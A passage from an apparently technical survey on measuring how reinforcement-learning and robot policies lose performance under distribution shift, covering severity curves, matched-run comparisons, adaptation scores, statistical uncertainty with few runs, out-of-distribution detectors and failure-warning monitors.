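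Everyone also played the original version first, so part of the later rise in scores may be ordinary learning. Blüml and colleagues suggest that fatigue contributed to the fall in Ms. Pac-Man scores. A second group that played the original version twice would have shown how much scores change without any alteration to the game.

People also had information that the policies lacked. The paper's example of a game page tells the player that all the cars have stopped, so a person who reads it can plan for the change before the first move.

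Many of the players were weak, too. In Boxing they averaged −2.8 in the original game and −0.9 when their character turned red, while random play averaged 1.5 and 1.1. Their scores improved, but both averages were below random play, so they are poor evidence about whether the red character makes good play harder. The averages are also uncertain because some games had only eight players. In the altered Frostbite, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1,369 to 15,306.

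The study shows that ordinary people could play most of the altered games about as well as before, or better, but it can't show that an expert-level policy could have kept its score. The networks it tested also each learned one game from scratch, so the results are not evidence about the general models of 2026, which bring knowledge from many other sources and can read a description of the change.

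### Severity curves

One score after one change depends heavily on how large the change was. A severity curve gives the score S(x) at each severity x. To reduce the curve to one number, testers can take the area under it, divided by its length:

average height = (1/x_max) × ∫ S(x) dx, from x = 0 to x_max

This equals the average score if every severity up to x_max were equally common, so the choices of scale and x_max are assumptions about the conditions of use.

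Chen and colleagues blurred the camera image as if it were out of focus, with three settings for the width of the blur. For two of their models, the results were as follows:

| Blur width, in pixels | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 92.5% |
| 0.5 | 72.5% | 68.0% |
| 1.7 | 27.0% | 37.0% |
| 4.0 | 0.0% | 1.5% |

If we join the points with straight lines, the average height up to a width of 0.5 is 85% for π0.5 and 80% for OpenVLA-OFT. Up to a width of 4.0, the average is 33% for π0.5 and 37% for OpenVLA-OFT. Which model is more robust to blur therefore depends on the range of widths. π0.5 is the better choice for a camera that goes slightly out of focus, and OpenVLA-OFT for one that is often moderately out of focus.

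The shape of a curve plotting success against the size of a shift can also reveal a problem with the test. π0.5's success rate fell from 97% to 74% with image noise of 1% of the pixel range, to 74.5% with very light image compression, and to 74% with a slight change in brightness. With much larger changes in brightness, the rate was still 74.5%. Most of the other models show a similar first drop. Even more unexpectedly, π0.5 did better with five distracting objects on the table (93%) than with one (75.5%).

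Three barely visible changes are unlikely to each lower the score by 23 points when a strong change in brightness lowers it by no more. Part of the loss may come from something all the perturbed runs share. Chen and colleagues matched the clean and perturbed runs by task and starting state, and interpret such drops as failures at the mildest setting. A run through the perturbation software with the severity set to zero would show whether there is a shared cause. If there is, their reported gaps are too large and the retentions too low, although the models' perturbed scores can still be compared with one another.

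### Equal noise levels are not equal shifts

Different kinds of change are not necessarily comparable just because they have the same severity number. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than 60 tasks for testing robustness, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) added random noise to either the observations or the actions of a PPO policy controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that has to move forward. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.10 or 0.15 in both cases. More noise lowered the return further, most steeply for policies trained without noise.

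The inputs in this task are joint angles and speeds, which have different units. Noise of 0.10 on an angle in radians is an error of about 6 degrees, which can greatly affect balance. On a speed of 5 metres per second, it is an error of 2%. The actions are motor commands between −1 and 1, so noise of 0.10 is 5% of their range.

The noise also enters the loop at different points. Noise on an action goes straight to the motors, and the body's inertia smooths out some of it. Noise on an observation first passes through the policy, which may amplify it. If a policy changes its motor command by 3 units for each unit of change in an angle, an error of 0.10 in that angle becomes an error of 0.30 in the command. A larger drop in performance from noisy observations would therefore not prove that policies cope worse with faulty sensors than with faulty motors, because the tester may have made the sensors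 much worse than the motors.

Severity also depends on timing. Gu and colleagues found that a four-legged robot's return fell further when they added noise to its observations every 50 steps than when they added noise of the same size every 100 steps. The standard deviation of the noise doesn't capture this difference.

Their comparison of training with and without noise also helps separate the effect of the shift from that of a harder task. If noise is present in both training and testing, there is no shift, so a return below the noise-free level reflects the difficulty of the noisy task and how well the policy learned it. A policy trained without noise faces the same difficulty in testing, plus a shift. When both policies are tested with noise, the noise-trained policy's return minus the other policy's return is a lower bound on the other policy's regret, apart from sampling error.

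These metrics treat the policy's performance after the shift as a single level. Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate impact of a shift separately from later recovery, because a policy that keeps learning may regain much of the performance it first lost.

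## Measuring the loss over time and with few runs

A shift may leave a policy's return unchanged in the first few episodes and remove nearly all of it in the last few, and a single average can't show this. Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate the problem with three imaginary policies that all average a return of 10 while conditions get steadily worse. One stays level, one declines slowly, and one starts highest and ends lowest. Suppose that over 100 episodes the first policy's return stays at 10, the second's falls from 12 to 8, and the third's falls from 16 to 4. In the final episode, the first policy's return is two and a half times the third's, which would reach zero around episode 133 if the trend continued. Running more seeds would not reveal these differences, because the average is 10 in each case.

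### The same episodes with and without the shift

Testers who control when a shift happens can run a policy twice with the same random seeds and introduce the shift halfway through only one of the runs. Fujimoto and colleagues compare the two with difference-in-differences, a standard way to estimate the effect of an intervention:

impact = (shifted run after − shifted run before) − (control run after − control run before)

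Each term is an average return. In a deterministic game with the same seeds, the two runs are identical until the shift, so the "before" terms cancel. The impact is then the shifted run's average return after the shift minus the control run's.

The cumulative impact is the running total of the difference in reward between the shifted run and the control run. If the control run earns 20 in every episode and the shifted run earns 20, 12 and 8 in the first three episodes after the shift, the cumulative impact goes from 0 to −8 to −20. On a graph, a straight downward line means a constant loss per episode, a steepening line means a growing loss, and a flattening line means the policy is recovering.

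Fujimoto and colleagues tested pretrained policies on nine Atari games. Some were trained with PPO and others with A2C, an older, related algorithm that doesn't limit the size of each update. Each policy played 100 games, with an attack starting at the 50th. The attack, the fast gradient sign method, raises or lowers every pixel's value by the same amount ε, in whichever direction disturbs the policy's decision more.

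Returns generally fell as ε rose, and they differed clearly from those of the control runs once ε reached 0.5. If ε is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is half the brightness range. PPO usually lost at least as much as A2C, and it lost much more in Qbert and Space Invaders under the strongest attacks. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the A2C policies are more robust to constant attack.

But cumulative impact is the generalization gap summed over episodes, so it favours policies with lower returns to begin with. Without attacks, PPO outscores A2C in every Atari game in the benchmark that supplied these policies. Dividing each loss by the control run's return would show whether PPO also lost a larger share of its return.

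### Forecasting when nobody controls the timing

On a deployed robot, the shift comes when it comes, and there is no control run. For this case Fujimoto and colleagues fit a trend to the returns so far and extend it over the next 100 episodes:

forecast for h episodes ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × slope

The level and slope are running estimates that give more weight to recent episodes, and φ is a damping factor between 0 and 1 that gradually flattens the trend. They surround the forecast with a 99% prediction interval, which is meant to contain 99% of future values. A confidence interval would cover only the uncertainty about an average. They chose 99% because 95% prediction intervals from this method tend to be too narrow. One policy counts as significantly better than another if its forecast is higher and the two intervals don't overlap.

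In the Atari version of this test, the attack altered images at random. PPO's forecast was significantly higher than A2C's in Pong and generally higher in the other games, though there the intervals overlapped. So PPO tended to look worse than A2C by cumulative impact but better by forecast. The attacks followed different schedules, but the metrics also differ, since cumulative impact measures the points lost and the forecast measures the level of performance that remains.

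Damping is a questionable choice for a policy in decline. The sum in brackets cannot exceed φ/(1 − φ), which is 9 if φ = 0.9. The steepest decliner in the imaginary example loses 0.12 per episode, so from a return of 4 its forecast would never fall below about 2.9, even if conditions kept getting worse. Fujimoto and colleagues use damping to prevent forecasts that rise forever, but it also hides a continuing fall.

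### When the control run is not a perfect match

Comparing matched runs relies on what Fujimoto and colleagues call the fixed-seed assumption, which is that the shifted run would have gone exactly like the control run if there had been no shift. This holds in a deterministic simulator, although calculations on a graphics processor can still differ slightly between runs with the same seed. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for non-deterministic environments.

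Even in a perfect simulator, two games with the same seed match only until the policy takes a different action in one of them. After that they diverge, and one may go better by luck. This might explain why A2C's cumulative return held steady or rose slightly under attack in Asteroids and Road Runner. The difference between the two games is a fair estimate of the attack's effect only when averaged over many seeds.

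On real robots, the runs differ from the start, and subtracting the "before" averages can help or hurt. It helps if one robot has a lasting disadvantage, such as a worn motor, provided both robots would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the early difference is only chance, subtracting it adds noise. Suppose each of the four averages has an independent standard error of 4 points. The standard error is then √2 × 4 = 5.7 points for the simple difference between the two "after" averages and √4 × 4 = 8 points for the difference-in-differences.

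### Policies that keep learning

All the policies above were fixed. If learning continues after the shift, a return measured later mixes the damage with the repair. Wibowo and colleagues studied this in their 30-by-30 grid, where they changed one of the five mechanisms after episode 250 and let DQN, A2C and PPO keep learning until episode 400. They summarize the response in a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1. Let B be the average success rate over the 50 episodes before the shift, A the average over the 150 episodes after it, L the lowest rate after it, and E the rate at the end. Then

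blend = A + (B − A) × (1 − A)/(2 − A)

score = √(blend × E) / (1 + T × (1 − E + L) × (1 − E))

T is the share of the 150 episodes that the policy took to get back to a 90% success rate. T is 1 if the policy never got back to 90%, and 0 if it never fell below its earlier average or never fell below 90%.

When the map's contents moved by one cell, for example, DQN's success rate averaged 0.96 before the shift and 0.44 after it, with a low of 0.17 and a final value of 0.61. Its adaptation score was 0.53. The scores in the table are means over five runs.

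| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Dynamics | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Initial state | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Policy implementation | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Reward | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

No method adapts best to every change. DQN adapts well when the obstacles start to move, while PPO adapts badly. Wibowo and colleagues caution that several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

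The score can be better for a policy whose performance fell further. Among three policies that all succeed exactly 50% of the time after the shift, one that was also at 50% before scores 0.50, one that fell from 60% scores 0.34, and one that fell from 100% scores 0.38. This happens because good performance before the shift also raises the score, so the separate components are more informative than the total.

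Wibowo and colleagues measure the immediate impact of a shift as the change in success rate from the last episode before it to the first one after it. But their success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one new episode can change it by at most 1/50, or 0.02, even if the policy fails completely. DQN's measured impact after the change of starting position was exactly −0.020, the largest drop this measure can show.

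The moving average also exaggerates recovery times. Suppose a policy always succeeds, fails the first 20 episodes after a shift, and then always succeeds again. The average doesn't get back to 90% until episode 65, when only five of the failures remain in the window.

A cleaner design would copy the policy at the moment of the shift. One copy, with learning switched off, plays many episodes under the new conditions, and its average gives the immediate loss. The other copy keeps learning, and its curve shows the recovery. The design also needs a third run that keeps learning without the shift, because the policy may still be improving. For example, PPO's average success rate rose from 0.73 to 0.81 after its action scores were rounded, but it stayed below that of the run without a shift.

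Even with learning switched off, a policy with memory can change its behaviour during an episode. Wibowo and colleagues count this as adaptation too, although the policy's parameters stay fixed.

### Detecting a fall in rewards early

If a robot is already performing poorly, waiting to average over complete episodes may take too long. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) presents a test that monitors the rewards of a fixed policy and can raise an alarm in the middle of an episode.

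Standard tests for a falling average assume that the measurements are independent and identically distributed, but the rewards within an episode are neither. A running robot that is off balance gets a low reward at this step and probably at the next, so its rewards are correlated. Greenberg and Mannor recorded 10,000 episodes of the simulated runner HalfCheetah and found correlations that lasted for hundreds of steps. Rewards also vary more at some points in an episode than at others. In Pendulum, where the task is to keep a pole upright, the variance at some steps was up to 100,000 times the variance at others.

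A plain mean weights all steps equally, so noise from the most variable steps makes changes in the others hard to detect. Suppose an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a shift lowers each by 1. Their sum falls by 2 but has a standard deviation of about 10, so the drop is only 0.2 standard deviations. If we weight each reward by one over its variance, the weights are 1 and 0.01. The weighted sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of about 1.005, so the drop is about one standard deviation. The plain sum would need about 25 times as many episodes to give equally strong evidence.

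Greenberg and Mannor derive their weights from the inverse of the rewards' covariance matrix, which also accounts for correlations. They prove that the resulting test is the most powerful possible if the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and the shift lowers every step's reward equally. If the rewards are not normally distributed, the test is still at least as good as one using the plain mean, given enough episodes.

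Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. In HalfCheetah they tested 40 times per episode for 50 episodes, and if each of those 2,000 tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm would be almost certain. They therefore assembled artificial histories from whole recorded episodes and set the threshold so that only 5% of these histories raised an alarm.

In all three simulated tasks, the new tests detected every increase in the penalty for movement, usually within a few episodes. In Pendulum, the plain mean did not detect the change even when the penalty was tripled. The experiments changed rewards and physics, not images, but the tests use only the rewards, so the cause of the change shouldn't matter.

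The weighted sum and the return can move in opposite directions, however. With a shorter pole in Pendulum, the test raised an alarm although the average reward had gone up. With a longer pole, some rewards fell while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the version designed for a uniform drop failed. Greenberg and Mannor recommend running a variant of their test alongside the plain mean and another standard test, a combination that was never far behind the best of the three.

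### Training runs and evaluation episodes

It also matters how certain a measured loss is. Fujimoto and colleagues used ten seeds, but apparently to run a single published network for each game and method, so their results are evidence about those networks. Showing that A2C is generally more robust than PPO would require training many networks with each method.

If n training runs each play m episodes, the variance of the overall average is

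a²/n + b²/(n × m)

where a is the standard deviation between training runs and b the standard deviation between episodes of one run. Let a be 20 percentage points and b about 46, which fits a success rate of 50%.

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 11.8 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 11.6 points |
| 30 | 10 | 4.5 points |

Collecting ten times as many episodes barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 300 episodes over more training runs cuts it by more than half. However, adding training runs takes more compute than adding episodes.

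Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, noted that most published benchmark results were reported without accounting for the uncertainty from having few training runs. They recommended bootstrap confidence intervals. A bootstrap draws many new sets of runs from the observed ones, with repetition allowed, and recalculates the average for each set. The middle 95% of these averages is the interval.

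With three runs on one task, this works badly. The lowest run is drawn all three times in 1 of 27 draws, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval stretches from the lowest run to the highest. But all three runs fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so if the scores are symmetrically distributed, this "95%" interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues make better use of few runs by combining many tasks. They redraw the runs separately within each task and then calculate one overall score.

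For that score they favour the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so one extreme run can't dominate the result. But a tester measuring damage may want to know about the lowest quarter. If 30 of 100 runs earn 0 and the others earn 800, the ordinary mean is 560 but the interquartile mean is 720.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks without any distributional shift. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs failed. A confidence interval for the average doesn't reveal this, since it shrinks as runs are added while the share of failures stays the same. Even a band of one standard deviation around the mean left out the failed runs. They propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles instead,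 but estimating those percentiles also takes many runs. If 30% of runs fail, an experiment with only three runs will miss the failures about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34).

A test of a shift gives each training run one score from before the shift and one from after. It is best to calculate the gap for each run and then an interval for the average gap, because separate intervals for the two scores ignore that both come from the same policies.

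### Choosing the checkpoint

A policy's performance can rise and fall during training, so the score also depends on which checkpoint the tester picks. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways to choose: take the last checkpoint, take the one with the best recent training episodes, or play a few extra episodes with some checkpoints and take the best. They trained PPO on seven control tasks with 30 seeds each, and judged every checkpoint on 500 starting states not used in the choice. The extra episodes added about 20% to the resources used for training and picked a better policy than either alternative in about two-thirds of comparisons. The advantage was greatest when performance had dropped far below its earlier peak.

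The *KAGE-Bench* results are optimistic because Cherepanov and colleagues used each run's highest score under the changed images. They wanted to know whether a method could close the gap at all, and they call the result an upper envelope. They also took the maximum separately for each metric, so the success rate and distance reported for one run may come from different checkpoints.

Some of the optimism is due to chance. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% under the new images, and each plays 128 episodes, as in *KAGE-Bench*. The standard error of each measured rate is 4.4 points, and the best score among the 50 will be around 60%. With 20 episodes each, it would be around 75%. Replaying the chosen checkpoint in fresh episodes removes this error.

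Testing on fresh episodes doesn't remove the optimism that comes from using shifted scores to choose a checkpoint. Reporting the maximum score across checkpoints can also make the gap between training and shifted performance look too small, because a shifted score of 50% can be overestimated by much more than a training score near 100%. To estimate performance in use, testers should choose the checkpoint under training conditions and then score it under both training and shifted conditions.

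### Twenty trials per condition

Real robots are slow to test, and 20 trials per condition, the number Morgan and colleagues used in their hardware tests, is not unusual. Suppose a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 trials in normal light and 10 of 20 in dim light. The gap is 70% − 50% = 20 points, and its standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3/20 + 0.5 × 0.5/20) = 0.15

An approximate 95% confidence interval is therefore 20 ± 30 points, or −10 to 50. Dim light may have lowered the success rate by as much as 50 points or raised it by as much as 10. If the light made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in three, given 24 successes in 40 trials.

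Using the same 20 starting positions in both lights can help, because the comparison then depends only on the positions where the outcomes differ. The clearest possible pattern is that four positions succeed only in normal light and none succeed only in dim light. Even this is weak evidence, because if the light had no effect, four differences would all favor the same light one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125).

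To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 70% to 50%, a tester needs about 90 separate trials per condition. Detecting a drop from 60% to 50% takes nearly 400. The 20 trials do not show that the robot is robust to dim light, because they are also compatible with a severe loss.

### The shifts are a sample too

All of these intervals treat the tested shifts as fixed, but the dim light in the example is only one of many shifts the robot might encounter. Researchers seldom report the uncertainty that comes from testing only some of them, even though it can be larger than the uncertainty the intervals do cover.

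Suppose a robot's success rate averages 50% across all the kinds of lighting it will meet, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between kinds. A tester can run 1,000 episodes. Running 200 episodes in each of five kinds of lighting estimates the average success rate with a standard error of 13.5 points, while running ten in each of 100 kinds reduces the error to 3.3 points. Repeating the same few conditions makes the estimates for those conditions very precise but adds almost nothing to what we know about the others.

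This only works if the tester draws the conditions at random from the range that matters. Cherepanov and colleagues picked their pairs by hand, so their averages have no exact interval, but we can estimate a rough one. Success after a change of background averaged 42% over ten pairs, with a standard error of 13 points. If those pairs were a random sample, the average over all such changes could lie between about 13% and 71%. More training seeds would hardly narrow this range, because nearly all the variation is between backgrounds.

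When the colour of the platforms changed, the reported success rate was 32%, with a standard error of 0.00. The standard error is zero apparently because it reflects variation between pairs of colours, and there was only one pair, from cyan to red. How the same policies would do on green platforms is unknown.

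## Estimating the loss when no reward is available

A simulator can calculate a reward at every step because it has access to the latent state. A delivery robot in a hospital has only its camera images, its actions and perhaps some motor readings, so testers can't tell how well an episode went unless a person watches it. Tests that look for a fall in observed rewards therefore don't work here. Testers also have no record of the right action for each image, and if the lens was smudged, they have no matching run with a clean lens for comparison. They have to use proxies, which are quantities they can compute without a reward and hope will change when the return falls.

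### Novelty, uncertainty and loss

Novelty is how far an observation lies from those in training. Uncertainty can be measured by how evenly the policy spreads probability over its actions, or by taking several policies trained from different seeds and measuring how much their action probabilities differ. Loss is the drop in expected return. Testers can compute novelty and uncertainty from a single observation, but the loss also depends on the consequences of the policy's actions.

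A novel image can be harmless. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tested a robot arm that had learned to pick up objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations. Its success rate was about 65% under normal conditions and stayed roughly the same when a person stood closer to the table than anyone had in training. But when they changed the height of the table by a few centimetres, success fell to about 10%. (The new height alters where the arm has to reach as well as the image, so this is not a purely visual shift.)

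A policy can also perform worse when its images look familiar. If a fault delays a robot's camera images by half a second, every image still looks like those from training, but an open door may have closed by the time the robot reacts to it.

The policy's uncertainty isn't a reliable estimate of the loss either. A policy with a mirrored camera can be completely confident and wrong every time. Uncertainty can also be harmless, as when a policy is evenly split between two sides of a pillar and loses no reward whichever side it picks.

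In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies had not agreed on what "out of distribution" means for a policy. They compare a detector that flags states where the policy's value is uncertain with one that flags transitions that were improbable in training. The detectors disagree when the value is uncertain but the transition is common, and when the value is certain but the transition is rare. Prashant and colleagues favor the transition detector in both cases, as follows from their own definition. Neither detector's output shows whether the policy will lose reward.

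### How a detector works

An out-of-distribution detector scores each step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some detectors measure how far the step is from the training data. Some learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, and use the prediction error as the score. Others summarize the last few steps with statistics, such as their average and how strongly each value depends on the one before, and check for unusual combinations.

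*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses random network distillation to measure novelty. One network is trained to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. Because it is trained only on familiar data, its errors tend to be larger on unfamiliar data. The method uses the policy's internal summary of the image instead of the pixels, to try to detect only the differences that matter to the policy. It scores the uncertainty of the planned actions separately.

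The threshold usually comes from normal runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds up the scores over each run and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from 50 simulated runs, or from only ten runs on a real robot. With ten runs, the threshold is at or near the highest total, which a new normal run has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding.

The most common measure of a detector's accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal step. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

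### The 2024 critique

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that the detection tests of the time were unrealistic. Most added fresh random noise at every step or made a lasting change such as stronger gravity, whereas dust on a lens causes the same error in one image after another. They also objected that the leading detectors judged each step separately instead of accumulating evidence, and relied on next-state prediction errors, which may hardly change when noise is correlated over time.

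In the new tests introduced with the detector DEXTER, the policy trained with independent noise, and at a random moment the noise became correlated while its size stayed the same. PEDM, the leading detector of the time, predicts the next state with an ensemble of networks. Its average AUROC was only 0.59 when the noise affected observations. DEXTER, which calculates hundreds of statistics over the last ten steps, did better in 17 of 18 such settings.

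They also added a rule for accumulating evidence:

total = max(0, previous total + score − average score in normal runs)

The rule raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In the simplest test, which contained only noise, DEXTER with this rule took 20 to 28 steps to raise the alarm, while PEDM with the same rule had not raised it after 200. On the older kind of test, DEXTER had the higher AUROC for nine of ten minor anomalies, but PEDM had the higher AUROC for nine of ten severe ones.

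*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a later detector that replaces DEXTER's 794 statistics with two, the average over a window and the similarity of the latest value to the others. The detector matched or beat the earlier ones with about one six-hundredth of the computation. Many different anomalies apparently change these two numbers, at least in the standard tests.

### Eight detectors and nine anomalies

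*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine anomalies in LunarLander, a game in which a DQN policy lands a spacecraft. It fitted the detectors on 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 runs per anomaly, with the anomaly starting a third of the way through each run. The policy receives eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, so the results are only indirect evidence about policies that receive images.

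They compared each anomalous score with a score from the same time step of a normal run. Otherwise, a detector can look accurate just because the end of a landing differs from the beginning. One detector, which measures how fast similar trajectories drift apart, had an average AUROC of 0.90 when late anomalous steps were compared with early normal ones. The same late-versus-early comparison still gave 0.81 on runs with no anomaly. When the time steps were matched, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.54.

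The table shows the AUROC of the most accurate detector for each anomaly and the number of steps that detector took to raise an alarm. The last column gives the shortest delay of any detector. A delay of 334 means the alarm never sounded.

| Anomaly | Where it was added | Best AUROC | Delay of that detector | Shortest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the readings | Recording | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
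| Readings drop to zero at random | Recording | 0.998 | 1 | 1 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Recording | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| Readings jump to a new range | Recording | 0.997 | 0 | 0 |
| Readings arrive late | Recording | 0.697 | 323 | 73 |
| Engine repeats an old command | Live run | 0.919 | 45 | 32 |
| Every movement is too large | Live run | 0.927 | 297 | 27 |
| Movements gradually become too large | Live run | 0.869 | 326 | 81 |
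| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | Live run | 0.636 | 334 | 146 |

Corrupted readings are easy to detect unless they are only late, because each late reading is normal in itself. Changes to the dynamics are harder to detect. PEDM was the most accurate detector for late readings and for all three changes in movement, but it was very slow. Its threshold was the highest score in a held-out set of normal data, and even clearly raised scores seldom exceeded it.

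A lower threshold would detect anomalies sooner but would also cause more false alarms. To catch 95% of the anomalous steps when every movement is too large, PEDM would also have to flag 17% of the normal steps. To catch the same share when readings arrive late, it would have to flag 85% of the normal steps, which would make the alarm almost useless.

The fastest detector is sometimes a sensible compromise between speed and accuracy. When every movement was too large, a detector based on time-series statistics raised the alarm after 27 steps instead of 297, with an AUROC of 0.90 instead of 0.93. When readings arrived late, the same detector was the fastest, but its AUROC was 0.53, so its early alarms were little better than guesses.

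### Why a high detection score does not measure damage

Mittag and colleagues label every step after the start of the anomaly as anomalous, whether or not the policy loses reward. In five of the nine cases, they altered the recording after the run had finished. The policy never received the altered readings, so its landing and reward were unaffected. These five cases include the four with an AUROC above 0.99.

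The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a robot encounters ten new kinds of lighting, and only one makes it fail. A detector that gives all ten the same high score and normal lighting a low score has a perfect AUROC, but its scores don't distinguish the harmful kind from the nine harmless ones.

To estimate the loss, testers need labels that record the outcome of each task. Without these labels, detecting a shift is still useful to an operator who would rather stop the robot than take a risk.

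### Warnings before a robot fails

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, used labels of this kind. They ran OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, on five simulated robot-arm tasks, with 100 episodes per condition, and recorded activity inside the network at every step. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle lowered the model's success rate from 57% to 17%.

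For each failed episode, software set the time of failure at the first moment when the robot picked up the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress. If none of these happened, the failure time was the end of the episode. Steps up to 15 before the failure counted as the pre-failure window. Mahato and Ren then fitted a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the network's activations and turns it into a score between 0 and 1. (The fit used a window of 20 steps, a mismatch that they acknowledge.)

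Within failed episodes with the black rectangle, the best version had an AUROC of 0.972. An uncertainty measure that compared the model's actions for slightly jittered copies of the same image reached only 0.496, so it gave no warning of these failures, although the network's internal activity contained relevant information.

The 0.972 is probably too high. The episodes for fitting and testing used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the regression may partly have fit details of particular episodes. If many failures were timeouts, the steps before failure were also the last steps of the episode, so anything inside the network that tracks progress would help identify them. Mahato and Ren therefore describe the result as a separation found in hindsight, not as a prediction.

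They then applied the same regression, without refitting, to episodes in which the image was shifted sideways or up and down. The AUROC dropped to 0.689, which is better than chance but much worse than for the shift used in fitting. A third test, which rescaled the colours, produced no failures in 100 episodes, so there was nothing to predict. This is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures in 100 episodes with normal images, and may reflect a fault in the test. If the result is correct, rescaling the colours is another novel but harmless change.

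On unaltered images, the same monitor gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode. Some may have been justified, because the robot also fails on unaltered images, but many must have been false alarms. Much of this is due to the threshold, which Mahato and Ren set at the 95th percentile of single-step scores, so 5% of normal steps exceed it by construction. Their figures imply episodes of about 380 steps, or about 19 such steps per episode. Requiring two in a row and pausing after each warning reduces the count, but a threshold based on the highest score in each episode would control false alarms more directly.

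### Prediction error at critical moments

A developer with recordings of an expert doing the task can try another proxy, the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's. Computing it requires no reward and no new runs of the policy. However, models with a lower average error sometimes succeed less often, as discussed earlier for single-frame scores.

*Critical Interval MSE* gives the example of a gripper that moves a bottle. The gripper has to line up exactly with the bottle's neck to grasp it, but it can carry the bottle high or low on the way to the destination. The journey takes up most of the recording and allows many good routes, so it contributes most of the average error, even though errors there have little effect on success.

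The proposed metric counts error only in critical intervals, such as grasping, insertion and fine alignment, which a vision-language model identifies from the video. The metric also combines overlapping action plans as the robot does when it runs, and allows for small differences in timing between the policy and the expert.

The test covered 27 policies with different architectures, sizes and amounts of training. A perfect metric would have a rank correlation of −1 with success, because more successful policies would always have lower errors. The correlation was −0.61 for the ordinary average error, −0.78 for the same error restricted to critical intervals, and −0.87 for the new metric. The policy with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best policy, which the new metric ranked first.

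The advantage was smaller when the test conditions differed from training:

| Shift | Rank correlation, ordinary error | Rank correlation, critical intervals | Shortfall of chosen policy, ordinary error | Shortfall of chosen policy, critical intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in new positions | −0.77 | −0.88 | 0 points | 0 points |
| New background and table texture | −0.68 | −0.66 | 12.5 points | 1.4 points |

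Under the visual shift, the new metric ranked the policies no better overall, but it came much closer to picking the best one. Many of the policies almost never succeeded under this shift, which makes them hard to rank by any method.

Both metrics need expert recordings from the new conditions, so they can't help with a shift nobody anticipated. They also measure the policy's errors only in states the expert reached, which leaves out errors that compound after the policy goes off course. In real-robot tests where different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations, the correlations were weaker and sometimes had the wrong sign. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could have the same problem, since it may solve the task in a way no demonstrator used.

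Even a perfect ranking of policies does not give an estimate of loss, because the order stays the same whether every policy loses 5 points of success under a new background or 50.

### Calibrating against measured losses

Testers have to compare a proxy with outcomes to turn it into an estimate of loss. Majumdar and colleagues did this for novelty. They took images from the start of normal episodes and edited them with a generative model to show, for example, blue lighting or a person by the table. They then measured the distance, in the policy's internal representation, between each edited image and the training images.

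Their policies failed about 35% of the time under normal conditions, so they set the threshold to flag about 35% of normal images. The predicted success rate for any other condition is then

predicted success = 1 − share of edited images flagged

If the detector flags 80 of 100 images with blue lighting, for example, the predicted success rate is 20%. Away from normal conditions, there is no theoretical reason for the share of flagged images to equal the failure rate, so Majumdar and colleagues tested the formula in more than 500 trials on a real robot under twelve changed conditions. The predictions differed from the measured success rates by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With about 20 trials per condition, chance alone would account for much of the 10-point difference.

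This is good evidence that novelty can predict loss for these policies and changes. It may slightly overstate how well novelty does so, because the detector used different settings for each policy, and the predictions for the second policy were sensitive to them. The method also can't predict the effect of anything the image doesn't show, such as a heavier object that looks the same.

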